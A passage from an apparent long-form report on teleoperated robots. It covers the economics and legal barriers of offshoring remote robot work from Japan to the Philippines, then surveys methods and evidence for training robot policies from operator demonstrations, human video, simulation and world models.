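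They began with the jobs that people can do from home. In 2020, Dingel and Brent Neiman had used survey answers about what each American occupation involves to exclude those in which people mainly work outdoors, operate machinery or handle objects. About 37% of American jobs remained. Employers may not hire someone abroad for a job just because it can be done from home, so Baldwin and Dingel turned to standard trade models, which predict the effect of lower barriers from the trade that countries already have. In these models, the more services a country already sells abroad, the more it gains when barriers fall. Most emerging economies sell few, so they would gain little even from a large fall.

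The estimate does not carry over directly to robots, because its list of jobs includes only those that can be done from home. That leaves out work robots would bring into the market, such as stacking shelves and cleaning rooms, and adding it would greatly increase the number of jobs that could move. The trade model also cannot be used to estimate how large trade in such work might become, because it scales up existing trade, and there is almost no existing trade in physical work done by remote control.

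Part of the reasoning does seem to apply, because countries that already sell services have the offices, managers and reputation to sell new ones. Telexistence chose the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry, and its job advert listed call-centre or outsourcing experience among the qualifications. If other robot companies choose the same way, the jobs will go mostly to a few countries that already have this kind of work, and most emerging economies will get few of them.

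### Barriers between countries

Beane warned that the legal, political and social obstacles might prove greater than the technical ones. The use of remotely operated excavators supports this. BuilderX, a Chinese company that equips construction machines for remote control, can connect an operator to an excavator on another continent, but none of its customers offshore the work. The wage gap exists and the technology works, so something else is keeping the work from moving abroad.

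Delay is the most obvious possible limit on distance. Beane put the theoretical limit at 1,800 miles between worker and robot, beyond which the time lag could confuse the operator, but expected people to work effectively from farther away. The article noted that American drone operators in Italy were 2,700 miles from Afghanistan. Manila is just over 1,800 miles (about 3,000 kilometres) from Tokyo. Light in an optical fibre covers that round trip in about 30 milliseconds, and even a trip halfway around the world and back would take about 200. Cameras, video processing and radio links can add more delay than distance does, as in Motional's 380 milliseconds between car and adviser. Indirect network routes add more. Delay hardly matters when a robot is recovering a fallen can, which does no harm while it waits. An excavator arm swinging near other workers leaves much less room for error, and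 delay probably discourages some of BuilderX's customers from using drivers far away.

Licensing protects only some occupations from offshoring. Many countries require excavator drivers to hold a certificate, and a driver abroad would need one that is valid where the machine digs. Training and certifying drivers abroad under those rules would use up part of the wage saving. Nobody needs a licence to restock drinks or, in most places, to tidy a house, so licensing would do little to slow the offshoring of housework.

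Insurers price a risk from past claims, and there are few for accidents in which the operator, the machine and the victim are not all in one country. They can charge more or refuse cover. A large construction firm might accept a higher premium, but a serious accident could cost it far more than it would save on a driver's wages. Telexistence's robots pose smaller risks because they work in a refrigerated back room that customers do not enter, and the loss from a typical mistake is a can of coffee. The commenter who claimed to have worked with the robot said, though, that staff could trip over its floor rails.

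Liability is a related problem. If a robot hurts a shop assistant while someone in Manila is controlling it, the operator's employer is in the Philippines, the robot's maker is in Tokyo and the shop may belong to a franchise owner. The injured person would have trouble pursuing an operator in another country, and would want somebody nearby to be responsible. A robot company can solve this by accepting liability for its operators' actions, wherever they are. It then has to cover that cost through its prices, and has a reason to start with tasks in which mistakes cost little.

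Political reaction depends on who seems to lose. Waymo's use of advisers in the Philippines drew criticism in the United States Senate over safety as well as jobs. In Japan, Telexistence can present its service as an answer to a shortage of workers. *‘No one’s raising their hand’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the country's population fell in 2024 for the fourteenth year in a row, and that forecasters expect the working-age population to shrink by nearly 15 million. A government worried about unfilled jobs has less reason to object to foreign operators than one whose voters fear losing their jobs.

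### In place of migration

Japan has been cautious about admitting more foreign workers, and Villonco described the robots to Rest of World as a way around this. Astro Robotics' president presented the project in 2023 as removing the need for Filipinos to move to Japan. According to Logic, Tachi's plan for staffing factories from abroad would divide the day between workers in Nigeria, Japan and Mexico. Unseen Japan reports that Lawson staffs some of its self-checkouts with people who live outside Japan.

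Remote work lets an employer use people's labour without bringing them to the workplace. Paul Roquet, who studies media and technology in Japan, sees this as the harm. *Telepresence Enclosure* (Roquet 2020) argues that virtual reality gives Japan access to the physical labour of foreigners while keeping its borders closed to them, and does much the same to elderly and disabled people, who stay at home. A migrant earns the host country's wages, can look for a better job there and may eventually settle. An operator in Manila earns a Manila salary and has none of these chances, but does not have to leave their family or pay to move.

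The receiving country also gives something up. A commenter on Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025) pointed out that immigrant shop workers would pay Japanese taxes and spend their wages in Japan, while the operators' pay goes abroad. Another, responding to the charge of exploitation, said the robots were standing in for Japanese workers who had never been born, and the Filipino operators had gained jobs they did not have before. The charge and the response can both be right, since the operators may be better off than they were without the job and still much worse off than they would be if Japan let them in.

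So far the robots replace very little migration. Convenience stores in Japan already employ foreigners on student visas, though shop work does not itself qualify anyone for a visa. A student in the shop can refill the storage shelf, clean the floor, sell tobacco and pick up a fallen can. Until a remotely operated robot can do most of that, shops that are short of staff will still need workers on site.

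## The view that robots can learn with few remote operators

Telexistence can sell recordings of robot movements only as long as other developers need them, and a growing number of developers expect to need few. People can do chores with their own hands while cameras film them, computers can generate practice runs, and general AI models can already supply everyday knowledge, such as that spoiled milk belongs in the bin. On this view, a company needs some operators to adapt what a robot has learned to its own body, and perhaps to show it an awkward task, but it does not need a fleet in customers' homes to gather data.

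### Why teleoperation is hard to scale

Each hour of teleoperated data takes an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone also has to get to the robot, put the objects back after every attempt, watch for accidents, and repeat all this for each new workspace. Teleoperation is also slower than working by hand. At the pace of the newcomers in Rayyan and colleagues' phone test, an hour of recordings would hold about a third as many examples.

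1X (2026), which itself employs remote operators, estimates that a conventional vision-language-action model needs tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to learn tasks that people find simple.

Filming people is easier than recording teleoperated robots. Ye and colleagues combined about 10,200 hours of robot recordings. The chip maker NVIDIA's Human-1M collection has a million hours of first-person video in which sensors track the wearer's head and hands, and the company released 100,000 of those hours in November 2026. O'Shei (2026) estimates in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that gathering as much by teleoperation would take a fleet of robots decades, but that depends on the size of the fleet. A million hours is about 500 years of full-time work for one operator, or five years for a hundred.

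Filming takes people's time too, but it needs no robot, doesn't slow the worker down and can happen during work someone is already paying for. Another collection, *Egocentric-100K*, holds 100,405 hours of footage of manual labour by 14,228 workers, about seven hours each.

### Learning from video of people

A video of someone tidying a shelf contains no commands that a robot could follow. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, describes how researchers at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech derive such commands from the person's movements. Collectors wear a camera on the head and, in most versions, one on each wrist. Software reconstructs the head's movement and the positions of 17 points on each hand. It uses the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate the pose of an imaginary robot hand, and the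 changes in that pose serve as the commands. Annotators describe each step in words. The researchers can then train on the human data as if it came from another type of robot.

They recorded three hours of video for each of three chores and five hours for a fourth. They mixed these half and half with robot data from the most similar task and fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model, on the mixture. Then they tested the robot on things that only the videos had shown. In a home where it had never worked, its success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying the top of a dresser from 25% to 50%. Its score for clearing a table with unfamiliar objects rose only from 53% to 63%. Operators had taught it to put eggs in cartons but not to sort them by colour, and the videos raised its sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

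Much of this still depended on teleoperation. Half of the fine-tuning data came from robots, and π0.5 had already been trained on a large and varied set of teleoperated recordings. The human videos did not help models trained on none of these recordings, or on only a quarter of their variety, but they began to help as the variety increased. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares this to abilities that language models gain only above a certain scale. On two tasks, human video was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of the robot's own data, but on the table-clearing task the robot's data led to a score of 65%, and human video to 25%.

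NVIDIA (2026) has since trained a model, GR00T N1.7, on much more video, over 20,000 hours, and announced in April that human data was "the most scalable source of robot intelligence". Its successor, GR00T 2, followed on 9 November. It learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours recorded with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. In a controlled comparison, adding human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

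Teleoperation supplied only about 5% of GR00T 2's hours, but that was 23,500 hours, more than twice what Ye and colleagues gathered. A dozen operators could record that much in about a year. The 10,000 NEOs in 1X's first year of production, working two hours a day under full teleoperation, would record nearly as much in one day. A company therefore doesn't need a fleet in homes to get this much teleoperated data, although a fleet would record data in many more kinds of kitchen.

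GR00T 2 also needs little new data for each task. NVIDIA gave a robot 50 tasks that it had never done, and it succeeded 40% of the time without any examples. With five demonstrations of each task, which take less than three minutes, it succeeded 95% of the time. If operators supply those demonstrations, they would spend only a few minutes on each new task. On one chemistry task, lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting it, a robot succeeded 65% of the time after learning the task only from people's own demonstrations. It still needed general recordings of its own movements to adapt the model to its body.

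Academic groups report similar results on a smaller scale. EgoHumanoid-V2 trained a humanoid on human data for four real tasks without any robot demonstrations of them, and it did about as well as policies trained by teleoperation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Vers un modèle généraliste de locomanipulation humanoïde* (2026). Another model, HumanWAM-Vanilla, learned first from 50,000 hours of human video and then from robot data. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) gives its success rate on a standard set of two-armed tasks as 92% in tidy scenes and 69% in randomised ones, which are more like homes.

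### Grippers without a robot

Kareer and colleagues could not reliably tell from video how far a person's hand had closed around an object, so their robot had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. A handheld gripper avoids this problem. A person does the task with a two-fingered gripper like the robot's, which tracks its own movement. The recording shows the same kind of fingers that the robot has and how far apart they were, and making it requires no robot or connection to one.

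In one of NVIDIA's tests, a robot arm learned to assemble a toy truck from demonstrations with a handheld gripper and succeeded 60% of the time. No operator had demonstrated that task on the arm. But unlike a leader arm, a handheld gripper lets a person make movements that the robot can't copy.

Kareer and colleagues also object that such devices make it hard for people to work naturally. A cleaner might wear a small camera for a whole shift but would be unlikely to agree to clean with tongs in each hand. Sunday's sensor gloves are a compromise, because the wearer can still use all their fingers.

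### Generating demonstrations in simulation

Researchers have long used simulation to teach robots to walk. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how they now also use it for delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. The research institute Ai2 trained a family of policies called MolmoBot on simulated data, none of it supplied by operators. The best policy handled unfamiliar objects in real rooms without fine-tuning, about as well as Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5.

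Sato and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo, use simulation differently, to adapt an existing policy to one workspace. They presented their system, DREAM, in August 2026. It begins with a short video from an ordinary handheld camera. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional image of the workspace, finds the robot in it, and uses the robot's known dimensions to work out the scale of everything else. A few photographs of each movable object are enough to generate a model of it.

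A language model then translates an instruction such as "put the fruits on the plate" into goals, in this case that the banana and the peach are on the plate. The model can choose only from kinds of goal that the researchers have defined, so its errors usually lead to missing demonstrations rather than wrong ones. A planning program works out what to grasp, how to hold it and which path the arm should take, and runs the plan in a physics simulator.

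Planning takes a long time, so DREAM plans only 50 demonstrations and makes more from them by moving the objects to new places, shifting the recorded movements to match and joining the pieces together. Only about a third of the attempts pass its checks for success and physical plausibility. The software then renders what the robot's two cameras would have seen, pairing images with actions as a teleoperated recording does.

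The researchers tested DREAM with a robot arm on two tasks: putting a block into a bowl, and putting a banana and then a peach on a plate. They fine-tuned two policies, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on up to 100 teleoperated or up to 1,000 generated demonstrations. Each trained policy had 15 attempts on the physical robot, with the objects in new positions. The table shows how many attempts succeeded after training on the largest datasets.

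| Task | Policy | 100 teleoperated demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | π0.5 | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Block into bowl | SmolVLA | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| Fruit onto plate | π0.5 | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Fruit onto plate | SmolVLA | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

Generated data did better in three of the four comparisons, but each time by a single attempt, which could easily be chance. With π0.5, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. SmolVLA learned almost nothing about the fruit task from the generated data, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 did not help.

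It took ten times as many generated demonstrations as teleoperated ones to reach this rough equality, which affects how the two methods compare on time. DREAM needs 36 minutes for the block task and 95 for the fruit task before it produces its first demonstration, then a few seconds for each one. Teleoperation needs no such setup, but every demonstration takes an operator's time. Generation therefore takes less total time after 73 demonstrations on the block task and 168 on the fruit task.

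Those break-even points compare equal numbers of demonstrations, but a generated demonstration is less useful for training than a teleoperated one. Sato and colleagues attribute this to needless wrist rotations and other redundant movements. The break-even points also imply that a teleoperated demonstration took a little over half a minute, so a hundred took about an hour. If each generated demonstration took three seconds, a thousand would take almost an hour and a half on the block task and nearly two and a half hours on the fruit task. DREAM was therefore probably slower to reach the same success rate. But computers did almost all of the work, since a person contributed only one scan, one calibration and one instruction, and would not have to do more for ten thousand demonstrations.

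Operators did not demonstrate either task for DREAM's training data. But they had supplied much of the data on which π0.5 was first trained, and the researchers used 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task to check the simulation. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, but in most cases their success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation.

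### Acting out a predicted video

A model that predicts video can generate video of a robot doing a task that nobody has shown it. 1X's world model, from January 2026, begins with a video generator that has learned from the internet how objects and people move. 1X trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video, and then on 70 hours of robot data so that it would learn what the robot NEO looks like and how it moves. When the user gives NEO an instruction, the generator uses the current camera image to produce five seconds of video in which NEO carries it out. An inverse dynamics model then works out which movements would lead from one frame to the next, and NEO makes them.

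In 1X's press release, Børnich presented this as a first step towards a NEO that can learn almost any task by itself. The test results were more modest. Given 30 attempts at each of a series of tasks, NEO did some that its robot data did not contain, such as ironing a shirt. But pouring and drawing were still difficult, and only the full version of the model ever succeeded in scrubbing a dish. Some generated videos looked convincing, but NEO's hand stopped short of the object or went past it because the model estimates depth poorly.

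NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts. When 1X generated eight videos and chose the best, the success rate rose to 45%. 1X suggests that another AI model could choose the video. A person could also choose it, which would be a form of remote advice. The system needed about 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement, so a robot that waited for each clip would stand still for most of the job.

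1X emphasises that the model needed no large stock of robot data and no demonstrations of related tasks, but it did need some robot data, including 400 hours to train the inverse dynamics model. Some of those hours were random movements, which require no skill from an operator, and 1X does not explain how much of the rest came from teleoperation. Even if all 400 hours were teleoperated, one person could have recorded them in less than three months of full-time work.

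GR00T 2 combines the two steps by predicting the images and the robot's actions together. NVIDIA also uses predicted video to produce training data in advance. Its DreamGen system generates synthetic recordings of robots, which reduces the need for manual demonstrations of every new task and setting, according to The Robot Report.

### General AI models that call ready-made skills

Some researchers now let a general AI model decide what the robot should do and leave the movements to a small library of skills. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Stanford and Caltech, that runs on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot explores a room while OpenAI's GPT Astra chooses where it should look. Astra then uses the images and laser scans to build a simulated copy of the room, so that the robot can remember things it no longer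 sees. Given an instruction, the model picks a skill and a target, checks what happened and decides what to do next. The skills include walking to a place, picking up and putting down an object, and opening a drawer.

The robot worked in a kitchen that it had never seen and where nobody had collected training data. It gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away milk and juice cartons. It also worked out which drawer held a person's medicine and fetched it. Two successful jobs are too few to show how often the robot would fail, however, and it was slow. The video of it taking an object from a drawer runs at four to 14 times normal speed. The robot also has no skill for loading a dishwasher or folding a shirt, and somebody would have to build those skills by teleoperation or some other method.

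*ATLAS* (2026) describes a way to add skills with much less work. A G1 robot learned each task from one video of a person and one instruction, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. It picked up rubbish on the way to a sofa and put it in a bin, and it carried a box. It relied on a general whole-body controller that the researchers had trained beforehand and did not change. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, by Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, describes a method that uses no human demonstrations. A coding agent writes a control program, tries it in simulation and rewrites it until it works. The finished programs had a 70% success rate without further edits.

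General models still react too slowly to control a robot's hand. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 set of robot tasks but took 18.56 seconds to make each decision. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds. A glass can roll off a table in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to decide, so a faster system has to control the hand while the general model plans.

### What operators still supply

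Video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. O'Shei notes that video also leaves out the torque at each joint, the sense of touch and the limits of a particular robot's motors. Someone wiping a table lightly looks much like someone scrubbing it, and a robot that copies only the path may leave the stain or push the table over. Hand tracking records the path better but still doesn't capture forces. 1X replies that NEO's body is so close to a person's that contact with objects feels much the same to both, and that NEO can usually do what the model can imagine. But ordinary video has no touch readings to teach NEO how to use the sensors in its newest hand, while a teleoperated robot records data from its own sensors and motors.

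Simulation has a similar problem with anything that is hard to model. DREAM assumes that the workspace hardly changes and that objects are rigid, which rules out laundry, wet sponges and a child reaching into the workspace. Even with rigid objects, the share of plans that succeeded fell from 100% on the block task to 62% on the longer fruit task, and putting away the shopping would take dozens of steps like those in the fruit task.

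Operators may also have to help a policy adjust to each new robot design. Google DeepMind (2026) presents a model that adapts to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data. Unlike help in customers' homes, this work grows with the number of designs, not the number of robots sold. The teleoperated recordings that π0.5 and GR00T 2 depend on also mostly need to be made only once, and developers can reuse them for every later task. Training may therefore continue to require operators, but not many of them.

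None of these methods provides a person to help when a robot fails in a customer's home. A robot that folded 95% of shirts correctly, the rate GR00T 2 reached on new tasks after five demonstrations, would misfold one or two in a load of thirty. Suppose 10,000 robots each folded one such load a day and an operator took two minutes to redo each failed shirt, the time NEO's operator took for *The Wall Street Journal*. Operators would work about 63 eight-hour shifts a day, compared with 1,250 if they folded everything.

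## What a robot learns from an operator's demonstrations

The three views of remote operation differ first on how useful recordings of an operator's work are for training robots. If a robot learns as much from an hour of work in a customer's home as from an hour of careful demonstration, a company with thousands of customers will have more good data than a competitor could afford to make. If it learns much less, the competitor may do better with a few dozen well-trained operators and no customers. A company that only wants to sell remote labour can ignore the question, because it does not need the robot to learn.

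### Why small mistakes grow

Behavioural cloning begins with n recorded pairs of a state s (the robot's sensor readings at one instant) and the operator's action a. Training searches for the policy π that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ℓ(π(s₁), a₁) + ℓ(π(s₂), a₂) + … + ℓ(π(sₙ), aₙ)]

Here π(s₁) is the action the policy would choose in state s₁, and the loss ℓ measures how far that action is from the operator's. The loss may count mismatches or, for an arm that can move by any amount, square the difference between the two movements. The formula does not measure whether the robot completed its task, such as folding a shirt.

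It also tests the policy only in states that the operator reached. When the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine which states it reaches. If it grips a sleeve two centimetres too far to the left, the next image shows a crumple that no operator produced, and the policy has no example to copy. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which leads to an image even less like those in the demonstrations.

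Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound:

J(policy) ≤ J(operator) + T²ε

J is the expected cost of the whole task, with each decision costing between 0 and 1. T is the number of decisions in the task, and ε is the probability that the policy errs in a state taken from the operator's demonstrations. The policy can make its first mistake at any of T moments, and that mistake can spoil up to T decisions, so the bound grows with the square of T. If a chore takes twice as many decisions and ε stays the same, mistakes can add up to four times as much cost. In some problems the cost does grow this fast, so a better proof could not remove the square.

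*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates the effect with a simple case in which a learner never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a policy makes one decision a second, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake each time.

| Length of the chore | Attempts with at least one mistake | Average time lost if the robot never recovers | Average time lost if each mistake costs one second |
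|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.8% | 1.8 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 11.3% | 7.0 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 45.1% | 149 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Doubling the length of a chore from one minute to two almost quadruples the time lost to mistakes. In a ten-minute chore, a policy that is right 999 times in 1,000 loses a quarter of the ten minutes. If each mistake wasted only a second, the same policy would be nearly perfect.

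Real robots fall somewhere between the last two columns, because a camera can show that the gripper has missed the sleeve, and a well-trained policy will try again. But a policy learns to try again only from examples of recovery, which flawless demonstrations don't contain. Ross and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the policy act and records what the expert would have done in the states the policy reaches. Training on operators' corrections uses the same principle.

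*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed the usual practice of using one network for every decision, whereas the 2020 analysis allowed a separate rule for each step. It found that with a loss that penalises the policy for assigning low probability to the expert's action, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task, rather than to its square. In tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall relative to the possible reward did not grow as the task got longer.

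Two of the conditions are hard to meet with human demonstrators. The result assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the error can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to undo. The result also assumes that the network could in principle reproduce the expert's behaviour, which is impossible when the expert acts on something the robot cannot sense. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of teleoperated robot hands, combines the two conditions in its definition of a good demonstration. Under this definition, operators should repeat a task in the same way, and the repetitions should look consistent in the policy's observations, not just to the operator.

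### How equipment and practice shape the recordings

How consistently operators can work depends partly on their tools. The most evidence on this comes from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which the Maniformer team at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot released on 11 November. The team's logs cover 207,030 hours of data collection, about twenty times as much as Ye and colleagues pooled. The logs record what operators do, but most of the paper's conclusions about causes come from small experiments, with 30 or fewer trials of each setting on a few tasks.

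One experiment compared three ways of steering a robot with a wheeled base, a waist, a head and two arms. In the first, the operator used only hand controllers, switching between modes to drive, bend or reach. In the second, software bent the waist automatically to suit the position of the hands. In the third, the operator's headset also steered the base and the head, so all the parts could move at once. The median time to pick an item up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 26.7 and then to 16.7, a cut of 53%. Wiping two separate patches of a table took 43% less time. Switching modes also puts pauses into the recording, so the faster arrangement should produce smoother examples as well as more of them.

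Operators need practice to work efficiently. Novices tended to move one part of the body at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements. Six people who worked at screens handled between 180 and 400 items an hour when they began. After five to seven weeks of continuous work, they handled between 790 and 1,030, or 2 to 4.5 times as many. An hour of recordings from a beginner may therefore contain less than a quarter as many examples as an hour from the same person after those weeks of work, a difference that total hours don't show. The group was small, and its figures come from logs, which can't separate the effect of practice from that of improvements to the system in the meantime.

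Operators differ in how much they intervene, even with the same equipment. In a test for *I3L* (2026), a method of training on corrections, one of three operators began with an intervention share of 35%, and the other two with about 16%.

Delay makes skilled operation harder. The Maniformer team calculates it by adding the time needed to send a command, process it, move the slowest part of the robot that the task needs, and return the video. Some sources of delay are easy to overlook. A filter that smooths out a trembling hand can take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute and still make the robot trail the operator by more than 200 milliseconds. In a simulation, operators took about 13 seconds to bring the robot's hand to a target two centimetres wide. With 200 milliseconds of added delay they took 26 seconds, and with 800 milliseconds about 62, because they overshot, waited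 to see what had happened and moved back. People hardly notice a lag below about 100 milliseconds, so the team recommends that as the target.

The target for delay affects the plan to hire operators abroad. An office in Manila can meet it for robots in Tokyo if the equipment is fast enough. For operators on the other side of the world, the delay from distance alone would exceed the target, so their recordings would probably contain more hesitation than ones made nearby.

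The team also timed how long people worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions with each type of display. The average was 62 minutes at an ordinary screen and 19 minutes in a headset. The headset figure leaves out two sessions, of three and eight minutes, as outliers. With those included, the average falls to about 16 minutes. Leaving out short sessions is hard to justify when the question is how soon people feel unwell. The fastest arrangement, in which the headset steers the base and the head, is therefore also the one that people tolerate for the shortest time. The team did not measure whether the recordings get worse as discomfort sets in. It recommends screens for long shifts in one place and headsets for tasks that involve moving, bending and searching, as most housework does.

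The robot's body also causes awkward movements. The team calculated from models of 25 two-armed robots that arms fixed to a table can approach a point on the tabletop from 80% of the downward angles tested, and a humanoid's arms from only 52%. Where the right angle is out of reach, the operator has to shift the robot's body or use a longer movement. Stiff arms cause similar trouble in tasks that involve steady contact. When an experienced operator opened doors with arms that held rigidly to the commanded position, 83% of attempts succeeded and the force peaked at about 120 newtons. With arms that yielded to the door, every attempt succeeded and the peak was 35 newtons. Less than a fifth of the logged hours were for tasks that clearly needed yielding arms, but another 39% were for tasks such as folding and smoothing, which would benefit from them.

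### What the policy inherits

The Maniformer team also tested how clumsy movements in demonstrations affect the trained policy. It fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 to move one block with the right arm and another with the left. Four versions each learned from 100 successful demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 contained pauses and detours.

In the most contaminated set, the robot's wrist travelled 21.5 centimetres farther on average than in the clean set. The policy trained on it moved the wrist 19.4 centimetres farther than the policy trained on the clean set. It therefore reproduced about 90% of the extra distance, but only about 45% of the added jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. It took 32.6 seconds to do the job, compared with 25.3 for the clean policy. Even a policy trained on a set with 20 clumsy demonstrations in 100 took 28.6 seconds.

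When an operator overshoots and comes back, behavioural cloning rewards the policy equally for copying the mistake and the recovery. A robot that has learned such a detour will repeat it on every job. The team trained some of its policies only once, and it did not train any on recordings made at different delays. Researchers have found separately that delay causes detours and that policies copy them, but nobody has measured how a slow connection during demonstrations affects the speed of the trained robot.

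Inefficient paths waste time, but a recording that lacks the information behind an operator's choice can leave the robot choosing no better than chance. In another test, a block lay outside the robot's initial field of view, and the task was to pick it up with the nearer hand. Some operators stood in the room and could see the block. The policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand 50% of the time. Other operators saw only what the robot's cameras showed but already knew where the block was, and the policy trained on their demonstrations chose correctly 53% of the time. In the third set of demonstrations, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing, and the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 attempts.

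More recordings of the first two kinds would not have helped, because the cue was missing from all of them. Foster and colleagues' conditions exclude this case, since no policy given only the robot's images could reproduce the operator's choice. Choosing the correct hand was only part of the task, and the policy that looked first completed the pick-and-place in 60% of attempts, against 40% and 33% for the others.

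A third experiment tested how calibration errors affect the policy. Two robots in the same posture can have different joint readings if their zero points were set differently. When 75 of 100 demonstrations had false joint readings and 25 matched the robot used in the test, the policy succeeded in 67% of attempts at the precise part of a task with test tubes, against 63% when all 100 had correct readings. Without the 25 matching demonstrations, success fell to 27%. When the zero points of the robot under test were wrong, all 30 attempts failed. A company can therefore pool recordings from many customers' robots, as long as some recordings match the robot being used, but it has to keep each robot properly calibrated. That may be harder in ten thousand homes than in one laboratory because of wear, knocks and repairs.

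### A crowd of novices and a dozen homes

Besides skill, developers pay for variety. They can seek it in the people who demonstrate or in the places where the robot works.

*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for collecting demonstrations from many people. It lets anyone with a smartphone steer a simulated robot over the internet, with several people sharing one graphics chip. In five days, more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries recorded 6,746 demonstrations of six tasks. Including an earlier user study, the dataset contains 7,510 demonstrations totaling 50.6 hours. The contributors in the five-day collection averaged less than an hour each, far less than the five to seven weeks over which AgiBot's operators improved.

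To make up for operators' inexperience, the researchers designed a short course in which learners place a gripper on targets, turn a beam to match a circle and trace increasingly thin lines against the clock. In a trial with 12 people, the six who took the course first finished later tasks faster and restarted them less often. However, the statistical tests appear to treat repeated attempts by the same person as independent, which makes the benefit look more certain than a trial of 12 people can establish.

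They also measured how far the robot's hand travelled in each demonstration, and trained policies only on the half with the shortest hand paths. This is sensible because policies copy detours, but the researchers did not train one on all the recordings for comparison. The table gives the average length of a demonstration and the success rate of a diffusion policy in 50 simulated attempts. A diffusion policy is a common type of network that turns random noise into a movement step by step.

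| Task | Demonstrations | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1,294 | 6 seconds | 100% |
| Pour | 1,026 | 17 seconds | 54% |
| Stack | 1,112 | 19 seconds | 58% |
| Cleanup | 1,023 | 24 seconds | 94% |
| Assembly | 1,007 | 26 seconds | 50% |
| Kitchen | 1,284 | 48 seconds | 12% |

The kitchen task was the longest and took up a third of all the recording time, and its policy failed almost nine times in ten. This is roughly what one would expect if mistakes compound, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because the cleanup policy did far better than the pouring policy even though cleanup was the longer task. The results show that a crowd with almost no experience can teach short tasks. No expert recorded the same tasks, so we can't tell how much better experts would have done. The rooms were also simulated, so the recordings captured variety in how people move but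 not in real kitchens.

In the user study, people with headsets finished a task in 25.6 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for people with phones. But the headset users restarted more often (42% against 29%), and their movements were almost twice as jerky. This trade-off matters for NEO, whose operators wear headsets.

BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), made with Unitree and the AI company Hugging Face, provides demonstrations from a variety of places. Operators spent more than 500 hours controlling Unitree's G1 humanoid in 12 real homes in Southeast Asia, using it to sweep floors, hang up clothes, set tables, restock fridges and pick up rubbish. The recordings include video from cameras on the robot's head and wrists and the positions of its 29 joints. Annotators marked more than 148,000 steps, about one every 12 seconds, using 161 different labels.

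These recordings cover ten times as many hours as COBALT collected, and they come from a physical robot among other people's belongings, which is much closer to what a household robot will meet. Twelve homes is still a small number. They average about 42 hours each, which one NEO under full teleoperation for two hours a day would record in three weeks. If 1X delivers its 10,000 robots, it will have access to over 800 times as many homes, but the number of homes doesn't measure how well the operators work.

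BitRobot lists "human operating style" among the things that vary between recordings, along with layout, lighting and clutter. A policy trained on many layouts has a better chance in a new one. But when operators do the same thing in different ways in the same situation, the policy gets conflicting examples, and Foster and colleagues' analysis suggests that it then needs more demonstrations. The ideal collection would therefore cover many homes and use operators who all work alike.

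How much the 12 homes contribute to a robot's ability is still unknown. In *Kimodo-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the collection in a 419-hour training set, and their policy succeeded in 60% of attempts on average across eight real-world tasks. But most of the policy is a frozen model that had already learned human movement from motion capture, so the result cannot be credited to the homes. A fair test would be to train one policy on 500 hours from a single home and another on 500 hours from 12 homes, then compare them in a thirteenth.

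### When a finished chore is a poor lesson

Recording demonstrations while serving customers suits training well in one respect. 1X's operators will see only what the robot's cameras show, whereas someone standing beside the robot can act on things the cameras miss. The Maniformer paper recommends collecting data remotely for this reason.

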